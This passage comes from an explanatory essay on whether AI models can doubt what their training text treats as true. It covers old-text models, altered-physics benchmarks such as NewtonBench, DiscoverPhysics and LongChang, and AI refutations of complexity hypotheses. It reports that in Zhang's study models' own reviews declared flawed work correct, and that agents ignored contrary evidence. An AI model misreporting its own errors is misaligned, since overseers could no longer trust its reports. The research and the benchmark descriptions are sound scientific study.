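Later knowledge is also hard to keep out of models trained on old texts. An early version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, and the 13-billion-weight version contains some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced a leak about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 in TypewriterLM to the way libraries date long-running series. A catalogue may list every volume of a journal under the year of the first issue, so volumes from decades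 later can pass a filter based on that date.

Post-training can also leak modern material into these models. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they admit that this gave it some modern habits. An earlier version wrote in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, building TypewriterLM's sample answers from old passages and allowing only words from the passage or from a short list of common words such as "the".

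Leaks seem to be rare. None of the old-text models that Luo and colleagues tested could correctly explain and date more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. But the models also recall so few events from before their cutoffs that this is weak evidence that they know nothing of later ones. In the Einstein test, a few leaked pages on relativity might push a model towards the right theory even if it could not recite them.

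### Inventions that came later

Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether models trained on old texts can arrive at later inventions by themselves. Their examples are Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers. They report no results on these.

Researchers tested whether models trained on text from before 1931 could learn to program. They showed each model a few short Python programs, then gave it new problems and 100 attempts at each. These models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though their results improved slightly with size. Every correct solution was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the model saw a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet,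 and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests that it had some grasp of what it means to undo an operation. But the test required the models only to learn something new, not to give up any belief.

In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) reports asking talkie about a later idea. Claude Shannon showed in his 1937 master's thesis that electrical circuits can carry out George Boole's logic. Current flows through two switches in series only when the first *and* the second are closed, and through two switches in parallel when the first *or* the second is closed. Sloan asked talkie whether there might be any correspondence between circuits and Boole's logic. The reply was "I think not", followed by the claim that logic does not admit of any illustrations drawn from electricity.

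Talkie ruled out any such correspondence, when it could reasonably have answered that it knew of none. This is a failure to doubt its own knowledge. Sloan acknowledges that the test was unfair, because talkie has not been trained to work through problems at length. The test also consisted of only one question. A better test would be to describe a few circuits, ask talkie which switches have to be closed for a lamp to light, and only then ask about Boole.

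More capable old-text models may do better. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues said they were training a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. They also estimated they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But later studies still use the version with 13 billion weights, which Yakura and colleagues describe as one of the largest models of its kind. Luo and colleagues mention the Einstein test as a reason to prevent leaks, but do not attempt it with TypewriterLM. A real attempt would also need German texts, because Einstein published in German.

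### Modern models imitating the past

A modern model cannot forget what happened after 1911, but it may be able to represent an earlier outlook as one among others. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies whose answer the model should give. One asks for the view of Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, on how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. Basu credited Indians themselves. A model that credited Macaulay, as a British government report did in 1882, would have roughly the right period but the wrong outlook.

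The researchers scored models on three main kinds of task: filling gaps in old texts, writing new passages or dialogue, and answering questions about knowledge and reasoning. The last group included 62 questions that tested whether a model would decline to answer when nobody at the time could have known the answer. Scores are out of 100, except on the writing tasks, where the researchers set the scale so that genuine historical passages average 90.

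| Model | Filling gaps | Writing | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, post-trained | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4, given the wrong context | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

GPT-5.4's writing score fell by almost 14 points when the researchers swapped the author descriptions between questions, so the model was using the descriptions and not just writing in a generic old-fashioned style. But even the best models produced pastiche, filling nineteenth-century dialogue with too many "thees" and "thous" and making female characters exaggeratedly pious. In a separate test, models that reason before answering picked the genuine passage over their own weak answers 71 to 84% of the time, so they could often recognise a caricature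 they had written.

Talkie did best on a different measure, which compared the probabilities that openly available models assigned to genuine answers and to false or anachronistic ones. On the gap-filling questions, talkie's base version favoured a genuine answer 39.5% of the time, against 10.8% for the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B. Talkie has learned the habits of its period but is bad at following instructions about them. The frontier models can follow the instructions, presumably by supposing what a certain person believed without changing the models' own view.

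Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on the difference between past and present, rather than from models that know nothing of the present. The same skill might help a model see its own outlook as the product of a particular time, but Chronologic does not test this. To describe the beliefs of 2026 as a historian in 2126 might, a model would have to guess which of them will turn out to be wrong, and nobody can check those guesses yet.

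### Worlds with different laws

Researchers who test models with altered physics know the correct answers because they write the laws. Four such tests differ in what they change and what they let the model do.

NewtonBench, by Tianshi Zheng and others, alters known laws in 12 areas of physics. An inverse-square law might become an inverse-cube law. Each area has 27 versions, which combine three levels of difficulty, three altered laws and three levels of complexity in the surrounding system, according to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026). The model is given the relevant variables. It chooses values for them, receives the result and tries to recover the equation within a limited number of queries, according to *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026).

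In the simplest case, two queries are enough to find an exponent. If doubling the distance divides the force by 8, the force falls with the cube of the distance, because 2³ = 8. The task is harder when the result depends on other equations as well as the altered law.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 worlds that depart further from ordinary physics. In one, the force between two particles alternates between attraction and repulsion. In another, invisible particles pull on the visible ones. In most worlds the model chooses where to release test particles and how fast they start, and in some it also sets properties such as their mass. It receives slightly noisy measurements of their paths. After at most 16 rounds, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts how particles move. It passes if the program's error is small and another model scores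 the explanation at least 9 out of 10.

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave models 10 to 12 descriptions of everyday events in a world with altered physics and asked for a small set of rules that explained them. The models could not run experiments. They then had to restate the rules precisely, use them to predict new cases, and review their own work. In the first world, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration (F = ma), so a steady push produces a steady speed and an object stops as soon as the push ends. The second world follows Aristotle's physics. In the third, called Decay World, every directly measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second.

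These three tests set the model a problem about unfamiliar laws, and the opening instructions in DiscoverPhysics state that the laws may differ from our own. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives no such hint. Its test, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes and tells it only to explore freely and report what it learns. The model can push and throw things and build its own instruments. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one law differs from ours. In one of them, for example, heavier objects fall more slowly.

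| Test | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench | Frontier models of 2025 | About 30% on complex tasks, and half that with slight noise |
| DiscoverPhysics | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% of worlds on one attempt, 50% within five |
| DiscoverPhysics | GPT-5.5 | 21.7% of worlds on one attempt, 36.4% within five |
| Parallel worlds | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro combined | 6 of 15 trials for F = mv, 6 of 15 for Aristotle, 0 of 15 for Decay World |
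| LongChang | GPT-6 Astra | 16.7% of runs |
| LongChang | Eleven other models | 0% |

### Familiar laws and weak experiments

A model can fail these tests because it keeps using the physics it learned or because it collects poor evidence. The parallel-worlds study shows the first problem most clearly, because every model received the same descriptions. In the F = mv world, Claude and GPT-5.5 found the right rules in all ten of their trials. Gemini went back to F = ma in four of its five, even though one description said that a block reaches its full speed the instant the pull begins.

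The overall score of 6 out of 15 understates how well the models did at this. GPT-5.5 failed three trials only because its rules were repetitive or badly organised, and 9 of the 15 trials pass if organisation is ignored.

In Decay World, the models nearly always predicted the right direction of change but often calculated the wrong amount, because they used ordinary physics for the arithmetic. For example, a model might reason that a 1% drop in a ball's launch speed lowers the height it reaches by 2%, because height depends on the square of speed in ordinary physics. The models in Zhang's study rarely caught such errors. In the F = mv world, six trials contained a mistake in the rules or predictions, and in five of them the model's own review reported no mistake.

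DiscoverPhysics shows how clinging to an assumption and experimenting poorly can reinforce each other. In the world where the force reverses, its strength is proportional to cos(πt/2), so it completes a cycle every four units of time. After 0.2 units, the force is still at 95% of its initial strength. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 measured over long times, noticed the particles' speeds oscillating and found the law. In another, it guessed early that the force was constant over time, ran experiments too short to distinguish a constant force from a reversing one, and grew confident in its guess.

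The model made that mistake because it kept its first hypothesis about the new world, not because it assumed real physics still applied.

Another world has 30 fixed particles of three hidden kinds, with strengths of +1, +3 and −2. From far away, only their combined pull is noticeable, so a law that gives every particle the same strength fits fairly well. The two best models submitted such a law in all ten of their runs. Like the coin learner in Berk's theorem, they settled on the closest of the hypotheses they had considered. Releasing a test particle close to a single fixed one would have exposed the error, but neither model tried it.

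The models did have warnings. In this world, GPT-5.5 fitted its law to the data four times in a row, and each time the error stopped falling at about the same high level. This amounts to a failed predictive check, but the model did not try a different kind of law. In two runs, Claude worked out from the data that the particles differed, then dismissed the result as overfitting.

Wiemann and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to insufficient experimentation, but their breakdown of 50 failed runs by these two models is more mixed. In 15 runs, the model failed mainly because it never considered the right kind of law. In 20, the main problem was that it handled evidence badly, by running uninformative experiments, mistaking a real effect for noise, ignoring the fitting tool or stopping too soon. In the other 15, the main problem was the program it wrote. The breakdown is rough because Claude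 Opus 4.7 sorted the runs, including its own, and had to pick a single cause for each.

The two models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 was more likely to miss the right kind of law, and its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds even as its predictions became more accurate. Claude's explanations kept improving with more experiments. Wiemann and colleagues cite an analysis of AI agents in eight scientific fields by Martiño Ríos-García and others. It found that the agents ignored evidence in 68% of their reasoning records and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%.

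### Noticing that something is wrong

A model told that the laws of physics may differ does not have to come up with that doubt itself. Yang and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model can do so. In one room, a hidden force drives a red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for a while. GPT-6 Astra saw the ball start moving for no apparent reason, postponed its planned experiment and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the ball restart in a similar way but carried on with its plan.

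Gemini may have assumed that the room followed ordinary physics, though it could not have had a prior belief about that particular ball. Or it may just have had little tendency to explore. It stopped exploring after an average of 11 of the 100 turns allowed, so it had little chance to follow anything up.

The scores of 0% also include some partial successes. A discovery counted only if the model stated the law correctly and supported everything in its report with experiments. Claude Opus 5 stated the right law in 16.7% of runs, close to GPT-6 Astra's 19.0%, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. GPT-6 Astra's reports nearly always passed that check, but usually failed because the law they stated was incomplete.

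Yang and colleagues then told GPT-6 Astra that the room might have extra laws and gave it a clue about the one it faced. Its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%, but it still failed in more than 70% of runs, so failing to suspect extra laws was not its only problem. Without the ability to build instruments, it made discoveries in only 4.8% of runs. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because the model normally stopped after about 40.

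The fifteenth room followed ordinary physics, so the researchers could check whether models were too quick to doubt it. They rejected 36.1% of the reports on this room, either because the model claimed to have found an altered law or because it explained ordinary events without enough evidence. DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a grey tile had less friction than the rest of the floor because a ball travelled further on it. But the ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result.

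### Ignorance without ability, and ability without ignorance

Tests with old-text models and tests in altered worlds have opposite weaknesses. Apart from what leaked into their training data, GPT-1900 and talkie have no information about what came later, and their mistaken beliefs come from the same books and journals that misled people at the time. But they are so weak that their failures are hard to interpret. The frontier models tested in altered worlds can design experiments, write programs and fit equations, but their training data covers relativity, quantum theory and many other cases in which a familiar law failed. In most of the altered worlds, they also know that they are solving a puzzle.

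The experiments also involve different kinds of belief. A model that concludes that force equals mass times velocity in a simulated world has supposed a different law, or learned a fact about a simulation. It can still believe that force equals mass times acceleration in the real world. Hla asked GPT-1900 to give up something its training text treated as true of the real world. That is closer to revising a belief, but if Hla's doubts are right, the model may have learned only to say what earned a reward.

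Experiments are also easy to run in altered worlds, and a good one can settle most questions within a few rounds. Einstein, by contrast, had to wait until 1919 for astronomers to measure the bending of starlight. A model that handled every altered world perfectly might still be unable to pick which of its beliefs about the real world to test first. Zahavy's argument that data alone cannot yield new axioms concerns that kind of choice, and neither design has tested it properly.

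Larger collections of old text would reduce the first weakness, but the amount of text written before 1931 is limited. Researchers can reduce the second by disguising the puzzle, as Yang and colleagues did. They can also give a frontier model a question that nobody has answered yet, so that the model, like talkie, really doesn't know the answer. In mathematics, some answers to such questions have contradicted what experts assumed.

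## Cases where AI refuted what experts assumed

In October 2026, AI systems refuted three hypotheses that computer scientists had used for decades to argue that certain problems have no fast solution. The models could not have learned the answers in training, because nobody knew them. So a model can reach a result that contradicts what its training text treats as likely. It is harder to establish whether any of these models doubted the hypothesis before refuting it.

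### How the hypotheses fell

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the best known of the three, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n switches and a list of rules such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying all the settings takes up to 2^n attempts, or about 10^30 for 100 switches. Researchers had found methods that take about 1.31^n steps, or roughly 500 billion for 100 switches, but the work still multiplied by a fixed factor with each extra switch. ETH is the claim that no method can avoid this growth: for some constant δ above zero, every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest puzzles.

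To refute ETH, someone has to find a method that takes 2^o(n) steps, meaning the exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were √n, for example, going from 100 switches to 400 would raise the number of steps from about a thousand to about a million. At 1.31^n, it would rise from about 500 billion to about 10^47.

OpenAI's model found such a method on 16 October and checked the proof the next day in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Anthropic's model reached a nearly identical proof on the same day, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that the model found the core algorithm with no human input. Both companies published on 26 October. Researchers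 posted simpler proofs within days, Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* on his and Gasarch's blog, *Computational Complexity* (2026).

OpenAI's algorithm also handles rules with any fixed number of parts, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. It therefore refutes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), roughly the claim that, as the rules get longer, no method does much better than trying every setting. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound on running time than the written paper, but it is still enough to refute ETH, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*.

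Researchers had used ETH to argue that many other problems are hard. In simplified form, they would turn a 3-SAT puzzle with n switches into a network of 10n points that could be coloured with three colours, with linked points always different, exactly when the puzzle had a solution. Anyone who could colour networks of N points in 2^√N steps could then solve the puzzle in about 2^√(10n) steps. ETH ruled out solving the puzzle that fast, so it also ruled out the fast colouring method. The conversion is still correct, but it no longer shows that colouring is hard. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers assumed ETH, according to GeekWeek. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in Santa Barbara, said the refutation could affect about 50 of his own papers.

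The other two hypotheses had been refuted three weeks earlier. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and a simple method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps. According to the hypotheses, no method could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

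These improvements have no practical use. The new 3SUM method saves a factor of n^0.0008. Ignoring constant factors, it would halve the work only for a list of 2^1250 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the hypotheses ruled out any reduction in the exponents, so even one this small refutes them.

### What the training text would have suggested

Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, gave students the usual reason for taking the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) seriously, which is that after more than 50 years of effort, the best algorithms for 3-SAT and similar problems still took exponential time in the worst case. Beame called it a reasonable conjecture that the problems are inherently this hard.

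Experts disagreed about how far to trust ETH. ETH implies that P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast solution, so nobody should have been surer of ETH than of P ≠ NP. In a poll that the computer scientist William Gasarch published in 2019, 88% of respondents expected P ≠ NP. Ryan Williams, a leading researcher at MIT, had publicly doubted ETH for years and felt "vindicated" when it was refuted, while Paturi was surprised, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

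A model trained on this literature would have encountered ETH mainly as an assumption. A researcher who proves "if ETH is true, colouring is hard" has not asserted ETH, so 800 such papers do not amount to 800 endorsements of it. ETH is much easier to doubt than an unnoticed mistake, because writers kept calling it a hypothesis and some argued against it. A calibrated reader in September 2026 would probably have thought ETH more likely true than false, but been far from certain.

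Experts had already weakened their conjecture about 3SUM once. They had earlier conjectured that the simple n² method was the best possible, but in 2014 Grønlund and Pettie, in *Threesomes, Degenerates, and Love Triangles*, found a slightly faster one. Researchers still assumed that no one could lower the exponent. This weaker conjecture, which left most of the work built on 3SUM intact, lasted 12 years.

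Some researchers had also hedged by conjecturing only that at least one of the three hypotheses behind much of this work was true. This seemed safe because separate communities had worked on separate problems without success. Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022) trace 3SUM to computational geometry, APSP to the study of graph algorithms, and SETH to work on satisfiability.

All three hypotheses were false. People with similar training and tools had made all the attempts to solve these problems faster, so the failures were not independent evidence. If there was a 10% chance that everyone was overlooking whatever it took to solve these problems faster, then the probability that all three hypotheses were false was at least 10%. Someone who gave each hypothesis an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would have put that probability at 0.2³, or 0.8%.

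### Searching without doubting

A model can look for a fast 3-SAT algorithm without doubting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, just as a person can look for a mistake in a proof they trust. It only has to suppose that such an algorithm exists. Whether it also doubted the hypothesis depends partly on what people asked it to do.

For an earlier release, on 6 October, OpenAI had its model try about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes part of the prompt, in which OpenAI asked the model to resolve each problem and present a full solution, even if the problem was "open". This wording left the model to decide whether to prove a conjecture or refute it. OpenAI may have worded its request about ETH differently. In Anthropic's paper, "no human input" describes how the model found the algorithm, not how it came to be working on 3-SAT. According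 to ENTER.CO, OpenAI has agreed to release the raw data from its ETH work, which could show whether the model also tried to prove the hypothesis.

Even when a request doesn't favour either outcome, a model has reason to try refuting the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), because a proof of ETH would also prove P ≠ NP, which nobody has managed. Suppose a model is 80% sure that ETH is true, but thinks it would have a 0.1% chance of proving it if it is true and a 5% chance of refuting it if it is false. Its overall chance of success is then 0.08% for a proof (0.80 × 0.001) and 1% for a refutation (0.20 × 0.05), so about 93% of its successes would be refutations. It therefore makes sense for the model to look for a fast algorithm even though it expects not to find one, and a refutation is only weak evidence that it thought ETH was probably false.

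Prompts from other projects suggest that the models' doubt had to come partly from people. Anthropic used a Claude model to find mathematical flaws in HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, and in a weakened version of the AES cipher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a prompt in which the operator complains that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". If the operator was right, the models' background knowledge discouraged them from looking for a flaw that existed.

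People also pushed the models to persist. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and found a new but weaker result. When OpenAI released the prompt behind another proof, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt was there to make the model put in the effort.

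Human experts also put less effort into problems they believe are hopeless. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* describes how another mathematician, Xiao Ma, then got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. The public model may therefore have had the necessary ability before anyone directed it to the problem. But Ma already knew that the conjecture was false, and telling the model so would have been a large hint.

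Impagliazzo said he would have preferred a human to refute ETH, because a human could have explained the thinking behind it. Such explanations from a model would also help show whether it can doubt its own background knowledge. Without them, researchers could ask a model how likely it thinks a hypothesis is before it starts work. They could also give it a fixed budget and a hundred open conjectures, then record which ones it chooses to work on and whether it tries to prove or refute them.

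Finding a refutation does not change the model's weights, so in a new conversation the model would still have treated ETH as probably true.

### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Once a computer has checked a proof, the model's earlier opinion hardly matters. Suppose a model gives only a 1% chance to ETH being false, and that the checker accepts a wrong proof once in a million times and always accepts a correct one. If the checker accepts a refutation, the odds that ETH is false go from 1:99 to about 10,000:1. In empirical research, a good experiment might be five times as likely to give a certain result if the favoured theory is wrong than if it is right. A researcher who starts with a 1% chance that the theory is wrong should raise it to just under 5% after seeing that result, and would need two more independent experiments with the same result to pass 50%.

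People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, which is a much smaller job than checking the proof. Lean verifies the statement in its files, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out that this does not establish that the statement captures everything in the accompanying paper. Of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released on 6 October, three had been withdrawn by the time Mowshowitz wrote, all from a group without Lean proofs.

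A counterexample can be even easier to check. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to refute the Jacobian conjecture. According to the conjecture, if a function is built from polynomials and its Jacobian determinant (a quantity calculated from the function) is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can reverse it. Anyone can test a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the function sends to the same place. According to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed because machines are good at working through large numbers of polynomials. The ETH refutation required more, since the model had to prove that its algorithm works on every puzzle.

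Automatic checking also limits the harm from failed attempts. Claude's 650 failed ideas about the Riemann hypothesis used computing time but misled nobody. If an agent instead ran 650 statistical tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, on data with no real effects, it would get about 32 spurious discoveries. This kind of persistence will help an agent in mathematics but may hurt it in empirical science, unless it keeps count of its attempts.

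### Research agents and contrary data

An agent doing empirical research rarely gets such a clear result. If its data contradict its hypothesis, the hypothesis may be wrong, its code may have a bug, or the measurements may be faulty. The agent has to judge which is most likely, and its background knowledge affects that judgment.

The analysis by Martiño Ríos-García and others comes closest to measuring how often AI agents fail to revise a refuted belief. In that analysis, agents revised a belief after a refutation in only 26% of their reasoning records, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many records contained a refutation. If all of them did, the agents revised their belief in 26% of the cases where they should have. If only 40% did, they revised it in 65% of those cases (0.26/0.40 = 0.65).

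R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a preprint of 29 July 2026 in which researchers had agents carry out entire research projects. The researchers took the questions from two unpublished conference papers and kept the original findings off the web so the agents could not look up the answers. They gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars for models and computing, and had them review the literature, write code, run experiments and produce a paper. The researchers who did the original work scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

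Two of the five recurring failures they identified are relevant to how agents handle contrary data. The agents were ineffective at backing out of dead ends and showed little creativity in responding to flaws in their research designs. However, two projects are too few to estimate how often these failures occur, and an agent can be stuck in a dead end because it can't think of anything better, even if it no longer believes its hypothesis.

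Other systems have been more successful at proposing hypotheses than these agents were at testing them. Google's Co-Scientist took two days to produce a top-ranked hypothesis that matched a mechanism a team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing. Robin, an agent system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, proposed using the glaucoma drug ripasudil to treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Human researchers ran Robin's laboratory experiments, so its success is little evidence of how an agent working alone would handle a disappointing result.

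A direct test would give agents a plausible hypothesis and a data set that contradicts it. In half the trials, the hypothesis would be false. In the other half, it would be true but the instrument that produced the data would be faulty, and the agent could discover the fault from a calibration file. An agent that always defended its hypothesis or always gave it up would be right half the time. Only an agent that checked the instrument before deciding could do much better.
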